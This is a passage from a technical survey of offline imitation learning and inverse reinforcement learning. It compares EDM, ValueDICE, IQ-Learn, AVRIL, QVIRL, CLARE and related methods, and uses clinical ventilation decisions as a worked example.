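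Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d with horizons from 50 to 500 steps and on the Atari game BeamRider with horizons from 50 to 300. After they rescaled the rewards so that the maximum didn't depend on the horizon, the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations was about the same at every horizon on Walker2d and fell slightly with longer horizons on BeamRider. In these experiments, the expert was a trained network acting on the same observations as the learner. Realizability is much less certain in a hospital, where a clinician may ventilate a patient because of something they noticed at the bedside that isn't on the chart. A policy that uses only the chart then can't match the clinician's decisions, so the guarantee for the realizable case doesn't apply.

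### Energy-based distribution matching

Jarrett and colleagues agree that a strictly batch learner should fit a policy without an intermediate reward, but object that cloning wastes data. The records contain the states patients reached as well as the action clinicians took in each one, and a faithful imitator should lead patients to similar states. The lower bound above rules out improving on cloning in the worst case, but real problems may have more structure.

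Their starting point is that occupancy splits into two parts:

log d(s,a) = log d(s) + log π(a|s)

Behavioral cloning fits only the probability of the demonstrated actions in each state. It ignores how often the learner's own policy would visit each state, because calculating that requires rollouts. Energy-based distribution matching (EDM) replaces this visit frequency with a model built from the policy network itself.

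For each state, the network outputs a score, or *logit*, f(s)[a] for every action, and the policy is π(a|s) = exp f(s)[a] / Σ_a′ exp f(s)[a′]. Adding the same number to all the logits in a state doesn't change the policy. EDM uses this spare number to represent how common the state is. It defines the state's *energy* as

E(s) = −log Σ_a exp f(s)[a]

and models the probability of visiting s as proportional to exp(−E(s)). Suppose the logits for ventilating and not ventilating are 2 and 1 for one kind of patient, and 0 and −1 for another. The policy ventilates both with probability 0.73, but the model treats the first kind as e², or about 7.4, times as common. If the logits are interpreted as action values, −E(s) is the state value V(s) from the soft Bellman equation. EDM therefore uses the number that choice frequencies leave undetermined to record how often patients are in the state.

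Each round of training has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of recorded decisions and compute the usual cloning loss.
2. Draw a batch of artificial states from the energy model by *Langevin sampling*. The sampler starts from a random state or one saved from an earlier round. It then repeatedly moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the energy and adds random noise: s̃ ← s̃ − α ∂E(s̃)/∂s̃ + noise, where α is the step size.
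3. Compute the *occupancy loss*, which is the average energy of the recorded states minus the average energy of the artificial ones.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The occupancy loss makes recorded states more probable under the model and artificial ones less probable. Training stops changing the energies once the two groups look alike. With the artificial states held fixed, the gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the negative log-likelihood of the recorded states. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to compute the constant that makes the modelled probabilities sum to one, which would require a sum over every possible patient state. The method works only for actions from a fixed list, such as ventilating or not, not for continuous ones such as a dose.

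### The objection to EDM

None of the four steps uses a transition. Swamy and colleagues argue that the modelled state distribution therefore need not be related to the states that the policy would produce. In their simplest example, every episode starts in the same state and no action leads out of it, so every policy spends all its time there. The energy model can still spread its probability evenly over all states, because the logits can take any values.

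Their more serious objection is that the occupancy loss can make the policy estimate worse. In an example with two states and two actions, a single parameter θ controls the policy, which chooses action a₂ with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ) in state 1 and e^(θ/2)/(1 + e^(θ/2)) in state 2. The expert has θ = 1, so it chooses a₂ 73% of the time in state 1 and 62% of the time in state 2. At θ = 1, the energy model gives state 2 a probability of 42%. How often the expert is actually in state 2 depends on the dynamics, which the model leaves out. Unless the true share is also 42%, the occupancy loss has a nonzero gradient at the expert's policy and pushes θ away from the correct value.

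More data does not fix this. If the expert is always in state 2, EDM settles at θ ≈ −0.39 even with unlimited records. Its policy chooses a₂ in that state 45% of the time, although the expert chose it 62% of the time. Cloning would recover θ = 1 from the same records.

Jarrett and colleagues argued that the occupancy loss adds no bias because it only uses the overall level of the logits in each state, which does not affect the policy. That argument does not apply to the example, where the logit of the other action is fixed at zero, so the level cannot change without changing the policy. A large network may be able to set the level in each state separately from the policy. This would remove the bias, but also most of the reason for using the loss. With enough data, the network could fit the recorded states perfectly by adjusting the levels alone, and the occupancy loss would provide no information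 about which action to take.

EDM may still help when data are scarce, because a network that has to model which patients occur as well as how clinicians treat them could learn better features for both tasks. Jarrett and colleagues interpret the method similarly, comparing it to multitask learning. They concede that the policy and the state model "are no longer coupled in terms of rollout *dynamics*", only through shared parameters, and describe this as the trade-off for working offline. Swamy and colleagues report that Jarrett and colleagues responded to their note with a blog post recognising the problem with the notation. EDM scored well in its original tests, especially with few demonstrations, which fits the multitask explanation better than the idea that the method recovers the policy's true occupancy.

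### ValueDICE

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, keeps the learner's true occupancy in the objective but rewrites the formula so that no rollouts are needed to estimate it. Let d_E be the expert's occupancy and d_π the learner's. The aim is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, KL(d_π‖d_E), which is the average of log(d_π/d_E) over the states and actions that the learner visits. A standard identity, the Donsker–Varadhan representation, turns this into a search over functions x(s,a):

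−KL(d_π‖d_E) = min_x { log E_{d_E}[exp x(s,a)] − E_{d_π}[x(s,a)] }

The records provide a sample for the first average. The second is an average over the learner's own visits, and estimating it directly would take rollouts. Kostrikov and colleagues remove it with a change of variables:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − β E[ν(s′,a′)]

Here ν is a new function to search over, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the learner's policy would take there. Along one of the learner's trajectories, the first day contributes ν₀ − βν₁ to the second average, the next day contributes β(ν₁ − βν₂), and so on. Each negative term cancels against the positive term of the following day, until only ν₀ is left. The objective becomes

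max_π min_ν { log E_{d_E}[exp(ν(s,a) − β E[ν(s′,a′)])] − (1 − β) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] }

where s₀ is a starting state and a₀ is the learner's action in it. A learner can estimate everything here from recorded transitions and starting states, because it knows its own policy and can compute what it would do in any recorded state.

At the optimum for a given policy, ν is the discounted sum of log(d_π/d_E) from (s,a) onwards, so it works like an action value whose reward is a log ratio of occupancies. This log ratio depends on the learner's current policy and is zero everywhere once the learner matches the expert, so it doesn't describe what the expert wants. ValueDICE therefore belongs with the methods that learn a policy without inferring a reward.

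The derivation assumes that the ratio d_π/d_E is bounded, so the learner must not go where the expert never goes. Kostrikov and colleagues normally mix in the learner's own experience, with a weight of 0.1, so that ν has values outside the demonstrations and the policy can learn to return to familiar states. A strictly batch learner has to set that weight to zero. It can still optimise the objective, but it has no transitions that show how to return to the recorded states after leaving them.

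Training a neural network on small random batches also biases ValueDICE's gradient. Batch training works well when the batch gradients average to the full-data gradient. But ValueDICE takes the logarithm of an average, so its gradient is a ratio of two averages, and the average of the batch ratios is not the ratio for the full data. Suppose there are two records, for which exp x equals 1 and 9. The full-data gradient gives them weights of 10% and 90%. In batches of one record, the exponentials cancel and both records count equally. Larger batches reduce this bias.

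A second bias arises because the average over next states is inside the exponential. For a given patient and treatment, the formula requires the average of ν over all the states the patient might be in tomorrow, but the record contains only the one that occurred. Larger batches don't remove this bias unless they contain several patients with the same chart and treatment. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged both biases and found that the simple estimates were good enough on their benchmarks, which were simulated robots. The second bias would hardly have arisen there, because a simulated robot's next state is essentially determined by its current state and action, but it could matter much more for patients.

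Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object to the biased gradient and also argue that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) describes this assumption as a requirement that samples come strictly from a stationary state-action distribution. Agrawal and colleagues say early termination is a common reason it fails. The cancellation needs every day to have a following day, so when a patient is discharged or dies on day five, no term cancels the last −βν. SoftDICE uses a different measure of distance, without the logarithm and exponential, and treats terminal states separately. Agrawal and colleagues reply that setting the value of those states to zero, as SoftDICE does, can introduce its own bias.

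### The Markov balance condition

Agrawal and colleagues avoid occupancies altogether and work with single transitions. If a demonstrator's action depends only on the current state, then the probability of tomorrow's state and action, given today's, must satisfy

P(s′,a′|s,a) = π(a′|s′) T(s′|s,a)

where T is the transition dynamics. They call this the Markov balance equation. Suppose that, after a certain chart and treatment today, there is a 50% chance that the patient has low oxygen tomorrow and a 40% chance that the patient has low oxygen *and* the clinicians ventilate. The clinicians must then ventilate 80% of such patients.

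The method first estimates P and T from the records with *normalizing flows*, neural networks that transform a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a complicated one through a series of invertible steps. Because the steps are invertible, the networks can compute exact probability densities, which the next stage needs. The method then trains the policy to minimise a weighted sum of the cloning loss and a balance loss:

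[log P̂(s′,a′|s,a) − log π(a′|s′) − log T̂(s′|s,a)]²

averaged over the recorded transitions, where the hats mark the estimates. Unlike ValueDICE, this needs no discount factor and no alternation between maximising and minimising. It also applies to the last transition of an episode in the same way as to any other.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that cloning suffers because it ignores the balance equation, which they describe as the only mathematical structure that ties the trajectory data together. But dividing the equation by T leaves P/T = π(a′|s′), the probability that the demonstrator chooses a′ in the next state s′. Cloning estimates the same probability directly from the same decisions, so with unlimited data and accurate density estimates, the two losses would lead to the same policy. The balance loss also only checks transitions that the demonstrator made, so it provides no information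 about where the learner's own mistakes would lead.

Any advantage must then come from how the method handles limited data, for example because the flows smooth over gaps between recorded states. The ablation by Agrawal and colleagues fits this explanation. With one Walker2d demonstration, the cloning loss and the balance loss performed about equally well on their own. Combining them, with weights of 1 on cloning and 0.001 on balance, came close to the expert's performance. Agrawal and colleagues have not yet derived a bound on how many demonstrations the method needs, so it has no theoretical guarantee to compare with those for cloning.

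## The view that a reward can be read from a value function fitted to the choices

Under soft-optimal choice, a learner can interpret the scores (logits) of a cloned policy network as action values. The soft Bellman equation then turns them into a reward with a single subtraction:

r̂(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − βV(s′)

Here s′ is the next state in the record, and the scores in that state determine V(s′). Suppose the network scores ventilation at 2 for a patient whom the clinicians ventilated, and V(s′) is 1.5 for the patient's condition the next morning. With β = 0.9, the implied reward is 2 − 1.35 = 0.65. If the same chart and treatment recur with different outcomes, the average of the implied rewards estimates r(s,a).

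This takes no rollouts. It also needs no search for a best policy, because Q automatically satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward computed from it. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves that each reward corresponds to exactly one Q and vice versa, so a learner can search over action values instead of rewards. The subtraction takes little computation, whereas computing action values from a reward is the computationally demanding planning problem in the classical loop.

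The choices don't determine the overall level of the scores in each state. Adding 10 to both scores for tomorrow's patient doesn't change any probability, so the cloning loss stays the same, but it lowers today's implied reward by 9. This is the shaping ambiguity again. In a plain cloned network, the levels depend on arbitrary factors such as the initial weights, and so does any reward computed from them. The methods in this family differ mainly in how they set the levels.

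### Successor features

The earliest of these methods assume the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). The action value of a policy is then w·μ(s,a), where μ holds the discounted total of each feature from that state and action onwards. Once a learner has estimated μ for a policy, it can compute that policy's value under any weights without further estimation.

Klein and colleagues estimated μ with *least-squares temporal differences*. Their method approximates each component as μ_i(s,a) = θ_i·ψ(s,a), where ψ is a list of basis functions and θ_i holds the coefficients to be found. For each recorded transition, the Bellman equation for μ leaves a gap:

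δ_i = φ_i(s,a) + β θ_i·ψ(s′,π(s′)) − θ_i·ψ(s,a)

where π(s′) is the candidate policy's action in the recorded next state. The method chooses θ_i so that Σ ψ(s,a) δ_i = 0 over the records. These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them directly.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the basis. Suppose φ_i is 1 on days when the patient is ventilated, clinicians ventilated on 40% of recorded days, and ψ is the constant 1. The equation becomes 0.4 + 0.9θ − θ = 0, so θ = 4 discounted days on the ventilator. But the candidate policy does not appear in this equation, so a policy that never ventilates anyone would get the same estimate.

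*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* replaces the linear approximation with a neural network, the *deep successor feature network*. For each record, the network's current estimates are used to compute a target, φ(s,a) + βμ(s′,π(s′)), and gradient descent reduces the squared distance between the network's output and that target. Deep Q-learning works similarly, but its target uses the best next action because its goal is to find an optimal policy, whereas this network only evaluates a given policy π and so uses the action π chooses.

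Lee and colleagues also learn the features. Before the reward loop starts, they train a network with two outputs on the loss

cross-entropy(recorded action) + λ · squared error(predicted next state)

The hidden layers shared by the two outputs provide φ(s), and adding an indicator for each action gives φ(s,a). Predicting the next state discourages the network from memorising the demonstrator's actions. The network's action output serves as the near-expert starting policy for the loop. The loop ends when the candidate policy's feature totals closely match the demonstrator's, or when the policy agrees well enough with the demonstrator on held-out records.

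The method returns a set of reward weights and a policy. The choice of features largely determines the reward levels, because a typical shaping term can't be written as a weighted sum of a short list of features. This reduces the ambiguity in the reward only by ruling out alternatives in advance. If the true reward depends on something missing from the list, the method can't recover it. Learned features make this less likely but leave more rewards to choose between, and their weights are harder to interpret because they apply to hidden units instead of quantities such as blood oxygen.

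These methods compare totals under successive policies, so they still contain the classical loop. SCIRL, a 2012 method by Klein and colleagues, removes this loop by using w·μ(s,a) as the score in a classifier and choosing w so that the demonstrator's actions score highest. It estimates μ for recorded actions by averaging the features that followed them. Lee and colleagues point out that SCIRL has no such averages for the other actions and assumes that their totals are a constant multiple of those for the demonstrator's action. An analyst has to tune that constant for every problem.

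### Classification with a penalty on the implied reward

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-Regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, fit the scores without going through features. Their method, RCAL, adds a penalty on the implied reward to a classification loss. With soft-optimal choice as the classifier, the quantity to minimise is

Σ { −log π_Q(a|s) + λ |Q(s,a) − βV(s′)| }

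where π_Q is the soft-optimal policy for the scores Q and the sum runs over the recorded transitions. The first term alone is cloning. The second favours *sparse* rewards, meaning rewards that are zero in most places. It also ties one day's scores to the next. If a treatment leads to a state with a high V, a near-zero implied reward requires its own Q to be high as well, so tomorrow's records affect today's scores.

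RCAL returns a policy and defines a reward only implicitly. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a learner can evaluate such a reward only at points in the demonstrations, and even there only approximately. The formula needs a next state, and the records don't contain one for a treatment that nobody gave. They conclude that penalties of this kind may improve the policy but do little to explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

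### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar wanted a reward that an analyst could query anywhere, and a measure of its uncertainty. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior distribution over rewards and uses the demonstrations to update it to a posterior. Computing the posterior directly requires the action values for every reward considered. Training a deep network to find these values can take hours, and standard sampling methods would repeat the training thousands of times.

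Their method, *approximate variational reward imitation learning* (AVRIL), trains two networks together, once. One outputs a mean m and variance σ² for the reward at each state and action, which define a normal distribution q. The other outputs action values Q. Training maximises

Σ { log π_Q(a|s) − KL(q‖p) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − βQ(s′,a′)) }

where p is the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a′ is the recorded next action. The formula subtracts Q(s′,a′) instead of V(s′) because AVRIL uses ordinary action values, without the entropy bonus. The first term is again the cloning log-likelihood. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, and the third makes the reward implied by Q probable under that distribution.

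For these two normal distributions, the divergence is

KL(q‖p) = ½(m² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

If m equals the implied reward, the m² term becomes a penalty of ½[Q(s,a) − βQ(s′,a′)]². Chan and van der Schaar prove this and note the similarity to RCAL. Like RCAL, AVRIL therefore sets the levels by penalizing rewards far from zero, but it squares the rewards instead of taking their absolute values. It returns a policy and a reward distribution for any state and action, including those not in the records.

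The reward network can also take only the state as input, which gives every action in a state the same immediate reward. Chan and van der Schaar cite an earlier result that only a reward of this form can be fully separated from the dynamics. Any preference for one treatment over another must then come entirely from the states the treatments lead to. This is a strong assumption in a hospital, where a treatment may itself be painful or risky.

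AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are less reliable than they look. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out that AVRIL has only one set of action values, so its reward distribution is much narrower than a true posterior, which would allow for many sets. They also found AVRIL very sensitive to λ, which the formula explains. For a transition with an implied reward of zero, the best mean is zero, and the best variance is 1 − λ if λ is below 1 and shrinks to zero otherwise. At λ = 0.5, the variance is 0.5 whether the records contain ten such transitions or ten thousand, because each record adds all three terms to the sum. In their tests on small grid worlds, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, even after they had tuned λ in its favour.

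### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn starts from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert do well compared with every other policy:

max_r min_π { E_{d_E}[r] − E_{d_π}[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) }

As before, d_E and d_π are the occupancies of the expert and the learner. H(π) is the learner's average entropy, and ψ(r) is a penalty on the reward. Estimating d_π normally requires rollouts.

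Garg and colleagues remove it in two steps. They first replace the reward with r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βE[V(s′)]. For a given Q, the policy that minimises the expression is the soft-optimal one, which the network's scores provide directly. That policy's expected total reward plus entropy from a starting state s₀ is V(s₀), by the definition of V. Multiplying by (1 − β) turns the total into the average that the formula needs. With a squared penalty, the problem becomes

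max_Q { E_{d_E}[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − β) E[V(s₀)] − λ E_{d_E}[r_Q(s,a)²] }

Only one function remains to be trained, whereas ValueDICE has to alternate between two competing functions. Garg and colleagues prove that, for finite problems without restrictions on Q, the objective is concave and has a single best solution. The choice of penalty determines how the method measures the distance between the two occupancies. A squared penalty corresponds to the χ²-divergence, a limit on the size of the reward corresponds to total variation, and a limit on how sharply the reward can change corresponds to the Wasserstein distance.

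IQ-Learn returns Q, which gives a policy. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q also gives a reward for each recorded transition. As with RCAL, a strictly batch learner can't compute the reward for other states and actions, because it has no next state for them.

### The reduction to regularised cloning

The objective seems to contain more than cloning does, since its first two terms involve next states and starting states. Kang shows that this is an illusion. The day-to-day cancellation that ValueDICE uses for the learner's trajectories also works for V along the expert's, which gives

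(1 − β) E[V(s₀)] = E_{d_E}[V(s) − βV(s′)]

The first two terms of the objective are therefore

E_{d_E}[Q(s,a) − βV(s′)] − E_{d_E}[V(s) − βV(s′)] = E_{d_E}[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_{d_E}[log π_Q(a|s)]

This is the cloning log-likelihood. IQ-Learn on expert data is the same as minimising

E_{d_E}[−log π_Q(a|s)] + λ E_{d_E}[r_Q(s,a)²]

The next state appears only in the penalty. Shaping changes the levels of the scores but not the first term, so only the penalty can distinguish between the resulting rewards. Kang concludes that the penalty favors some of these rewards over others but does not identify the true one.

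The 80/20 example shows what this preference does. Clinicians choose action a 80% of the time in state s, a leads to state x, b leads to state y, and β = 0.9. Suppose that x and y are the last states of the stay, with nothing left to decide, so their values are simply their rewards. If the penalty is too light to disturb the 80/20 fit and every recorded decision counts equally, the levels minimise

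0.8[ln 0.8 + V(s) − 0.9V(x)]² + 0.2[ln 0.2 + V(s) − 0.9V(y)]² + 0.8V(x)² + 0.2V(y)²

The solution is V(s) = 0.50, V(x) = 0.14 and V(y) = −0.55. The squared penalty spreads the preference for a over both days. The immediate advantage of a over b is 0.77, and the advantage of x over y is 0.69. RCAL's absolute penalty puts the whole preference on the first day, with a reward of −1.39 for b and zero everywhere else. If the reward can depend only on the state, the whole preference has to come from x and y.

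| Reward | Immediate reward of a minus b | V(x) − V(y) | Predicted share choosing a if both actions lead to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, if clinicians dislike a but value x | −0.41 | 2.00 | 40% |
| Absolute penalty, as in RCAL | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Squared penalty, as in IQ-Learn | 0.77 | 0.69 | 68% |
| Reward that depends only on the state | 0 | 1.54 | 50% |

All four rewards fit the records perfectly. Both penalties give the immediate reward the wrong sign, although they would have done better if the clinicians had liked a for its own sake. The last column shows how far apart their predictions are once the dynamics change.

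A heavier penalty also distorts the policy. In a one-day stay there is no next state, so the implied reward is just Q. If clinicians ventilate 73% of patients, fitting with λ = 0.25 gives scores of about 0.18 for ventilating and −0.50 for not ventilating. The resulting policy ventilates only 66% of patients, which makes it more random than the clinicians.

### The case for the penalty

Garg and colleagues derive the same offline formula and remark that it resembles regularised behavioural cloning. They also note that it matches conservative Q-learning, a method for offline reinforcement learning, with every reward set to zero. They argue that the penalty matters because it brings the dynamics into a method that would otherwise ignore them. It requires the value of today's treatment to be consistent with the value of tomorrow's state. When demonstrations are scarce, this may stop a network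 from fitting accidental patterns in the actions. In their offline tests, IQ-Learn outperformed plain cloning, and they report that the learned rewards correlate strongly with the true ones in simulated tasks.

This is a reasonable defence of IQ-Learn as a way to learn a policy. Despite the reduction, the two methods can perform differently on limited data, just as adding a penalty to a regression can change its predictions. The defence of the reward is weaker. A high correlation in a simulator shows that the penalty favoured suitable rewards for that task, but an analyst with hospital records can't check whether it does so for the clinicians. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which makes them difficult to transfer to a new environment. A smaller problem is that when outcomes are random, squaring a difference based on one recorded next state introduces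 double-sampling bias into the penalty.

### What further transitions would change

When the learner can interact with the environment, Garg and colleagues instead estimate the starting-value term by averaging V(s) − βV(s′) over transitions, half from the expert and half from the learner's own experience. They found that this gave more stable training than using starting states alone, where the network tended to overfit V(s₀). They say the simplification to regularised cloning does not apply to this version.

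With exact averages, however, the two versions have the same objective. The cancellation above holds for any policy's occupancy, so the learner's transitions and the expert's give the same value for (1 − β) E[V(s₀)]. The benefit must therefore arise because data are limited and networks are imperfect. The learner's transitions train V in states the expert rarely reached, where the network would otherwise have to extrapolate.

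Supplementary data also let the learner compute an implied reward for more actions. If another hospital's records show what happens to similar patients without ventilation, the learner has a next state to put into the formula. But V in that state still depends on the level of the scores there, which neither extra transitions nor a simulator can determine.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work sets the levels in several ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the anchor action, whose reward is assumed known in every state, to a broader class of constraints, such as requiring the average reward across actions to be zero in each state. It fits the policy by classification and finds the action values through a series of regressions. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) relies on pessimism, meaning that it penalises high values for actions on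 which there is little data. It alternates between estimating conservative action values for the current reward and revising the reward to make the expert's actions more likely.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, describe a fully offline method, LFIRL, whose three stages mention neither an anchor action nor a pessimism penalty. It starts with a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. To do this, the network has to learn in which direction an action becomes more probable. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and V doesn't depend on the action, this direction is also the gradient of Q:

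∂ log π(a|s)/∂a = ∂Q(s,a)/∂a

Suppose clinicians choose doses for a patient from a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1. The gradient is 1 at a dose of 4 and −1 at a dose of 6, so Q must be −(a − 5)²/2 plus a constant for that patient. The first stage of LFIRL fits Q to these gradients and estimates V from it. The second stage infers the missing constant for each state, and the third subtracts the discounted next value from Q to obtain the reward.

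Chen and colleagues report faster training with strong reward recovery. Skipping the loop still leaves the identification problem, because the choices do not determine the constant for each state. The second stage must rely on some further assumption or preference to set it.

Bajgar and colleagues' *Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning* (QVIRL) instead keeps the levels of the action values uncertain. Its network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each action value, along with a list of numbers that determines how strongly different action values are correlated. Suppose the values of ventilating and not ventilating each have a standard deviation of 3, with a correlation of 0.99. The standard deviation of their difference is then only 0.42. The method can therefore estimate which treatment clinicians prefer with fair confidence, even though its estimate of how good it is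 to be in that state remains very uncertain.

Subtracting the discounted next value gives a distribution over rewards. Training minimises

−Σ log p(a|s) + KL(q_R‖p_R)

where p(a|s) is the probability of the recorded action after averaging over the uncertain action values, q_R is the resulting reward distribution, and p_R is the prior. Like AVRIL, the method uses ordinary action values, so the next value is the maximum over actions. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, and QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution to keep the calculation fast.

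QVIRL needs no anchor action and no pessimism penalty. The prior still influences which rewards look most plausible, but the analyst can see from the width of the distribution how much remains undecided. In the grid-world tests where AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 52% of the time, QVIRL's contained it 90% of the time. Those tests used known dynamics and normally distributed rewards, which suited QVIRL's normal prior. A prior for clinicians' goals would be much harder to justify.

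QVIRL can run on demonstrations alone, but Bajgar and colleagues include such tests mainly for comparison with earlier methods. They recommend adding other transitions because demonstrations alone don't train the network's uncertainty estimates in states the expert never visited, where an analyst would most need them to be reliable.

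## The view that the dynamics should be estimated and the estimate distrusted

Methods that compute a reward from action values can't do so for a treatment that nobody gave, because the records contain no next state for it. Another group fills this gap by learning a model of the dynamics from recorded transitions and using it in place of a simulator. The learner can then run the whole classical loop, including planning and rollouts, inside the model. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that a learner who knows the dynamics can improve on cloning in the worst case, so a good estimate might capture part of that improvement.

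A learned model is least accurate where records are scarce, and planning makes the errors worse. Suppose ten treatment plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their values have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner will choose the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate will be too high by 1.54 on average.

In inverse reinforcement learning, these errors also distort the reward. Suppose the clinicians' patients average six discounted days of normal blood oxygen, but a faulty model predicts nine for a candidate policy that never ventilates anyone. Because the candidate's total is higher, the reward update lowers the reward for normal oxygen. The clinicians then appear to care little about oxygen, only because the model is wrong about how to achieve it.

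The usual remedy is pessimism: a penalty keeps the planner away from the places where the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Offline maximum-likelihood IRL

Zeng and colleagues look for the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely, assuming the policy comes from planning in a penalised model. Their algorithm has five steps.

1. Fit the model. Several neural networks learn from the recorded transitions, and each outputs a normal distribution over the next state, with mean μ_i(s,a) and covariance matrix Σ_i(s,a).
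2. Set the penalty. One option is U(s,a) = −max_i ‖Σ_i(s,a)‖, which is larger in size where any of the networks predicts a wide spread of outcomes.
3. Improve the policy under the current reward. The action values now satisfy Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + β E[V(s′)], with the average taken over the model's predictions, and the policy chooses softly between them.
4. Update the reward. Take one expert trajectory from the records and one rollout of the policy in the model. Then change the reward's parameters to raise the expert's discounted total relative to the rollout's.
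5. Return to step 3, leaving the model and penalty as they are.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, step 4 compares feature totals, as the classical loop does. Finding the best policy for every reward would take too long, so step 3 only partly optimizes the policy. In the experiments, step 3 ran for 20 episodes inside the model before each reward update.

The penalty in step 2 measures how random the networks predict the outcome will be, which is different from how uncertain that prediction is because of limited data. If a treatment has variable results, well-trained networks will predict a wide spread no matter how many records they are trained on. This version of U therefore penalises treatments with variable results as well as unfamiliar ones.

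Kang describes the method as essentially a neural version of the Hotz–Miller approach from economics, with the penalty as the only substantive addition, and notes that the same penalty could be added to other estimators.

**The guarantee.** Let L be the expected discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the learned policy. The algorithm maximises an approximation, L̂, because its rollouts happen in the model while the expert's records come from the world. Zeng and colleagues show that

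|L − L̂| ≤ [βC/(1 − β)] · E_{d_E} ‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁

where P is the true dynamics, P̂ is the model, and the last factor adds up the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. If the reward is at most C_r in size and the penalty at most C_u, then C = (C_r + C_u + log of the number of actions)/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, two actions, and limits of 1 on both the reward and the penalty, the factor in front is about 242. An average model error of 0.01 then allows a gap of 2.4, or 0.24 per decision after discounting. This is large compared with the average log loss of 0.58 for a perfect prediction of a 73/27 choice.

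The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and enough recorded transitions for *every* state-action pair that the expert visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that maximises L̂ then has a likelihood within ε of the best possible. The required number of transitions is proportional to 1/ε² and grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/(1 − β), so raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies it by about 18.

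Two further theorems concern the algorithm. It approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer improve the objective, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds, up to errors in the planning step. If the reward is linear in its parameters, any such point is a global optimum. The convergence result assumes that every state in the model is reachable from every other state. Hospital stays that end in discharge or death satisfy this only if the analyst treats each ending as leading to a new admission.

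**What the guarantee leaves open.** None of the three theorems bounds the distance between the learned reward and the true one. The reason follows from the earlier result that shaping is the only freedom left when the dynamics are known. With a sufficiently flexible reward, *any* model P̂, penalty U and state values V are compatible with the expert's policy, because the reward

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − β E_P̂[V(s′)] − U(s,a)

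reproduces that policy exactly, where π_E is the expert's policy. A perfect likelihood therefore doesn't show that the model or penalty is right, since the reward can compensate for errors in both.

Suppose clinicians choose action a 80% of the time and action b 20% of the time, and both lead to the same state. The immediate reward of a must then be 1.39 higher than that of b. But if the model is less certain about b because it has fewer examples of it, the penalties might be −0.5 for a and −2 for b. The fitted difference in reward becomes 1.39 − 1.5 = −0.11, so the clinicians seem to prefer b slightly, even though they usually choose a.

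Zeng and colleagues tested their learned reward by using it to label transitions from a different dataset and training a new policy on them. The new policy performed about as well as one trained with the full method on that dataset. This shows that the reward is useful for control, but both datasets came from the same simulated robots, so a shaped version of the true reward would also have passed this test.

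### CLARE

Yue and colleagues build the pessimism into the reward. Their method, CLARE, uses expert records and a larger set of lower-quality ones, and alternates between improving a policy in a learned model and revising the reward to minimise

E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_all[η r] + E[r²]

The first term averages the reward over the policy's rollouts in the model, the second over the expert's records, and the third over all the records, with each record weighted by η. The last term penalizes large rewards. The revision therefore lowers the reward where the policy goes in the model and raises it where the expert went.

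A bound on the policy's shortfall motivates the weights. For rewards between −1 and 1, the average reward per step falls short of the expert's by at most

[2β/(1 − β)] · (model error where the policy goes) + 2 · (distance from the expert's records) + 2 · (sampling error in those records)

All three are total variation distances, which range from 0 to 1. With β = 0.9, the first coefficient is 18, so one percentage point of model error counts as much as nine percentage points of departure from the expert. Following the expert into a place where the model is very inaccurate can therefore be worse than avoiding that place.

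In practice, the analyst picks a cutoff u for the model's uncertainty. CLARE removes expert records above the cutoff from the target and divides their weight equally among all records below it, including non-expert ones. Suppose there are 100 expert records and 900 others, and 80 of the expert records and 720 of the others fall below the cutoff. The 20 expert records above it carried 20% of the weight, which CLARE divides among the 800 records below it. The remaining expert records end up with 82% of the total weight and the non-expert ones with 18%, so the reward describes a mixture of the two groups.

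Zeng and colleagues object that when most of the data come from poor behaviour, matching a mixture of this kind produces a reward that favours that behaviour. The weights support this objection, but the size of the problem depends on how many expert records the model predicts with uncertainty. If there were none, the non-expert records would get no weight in the target and would only help to train the model.

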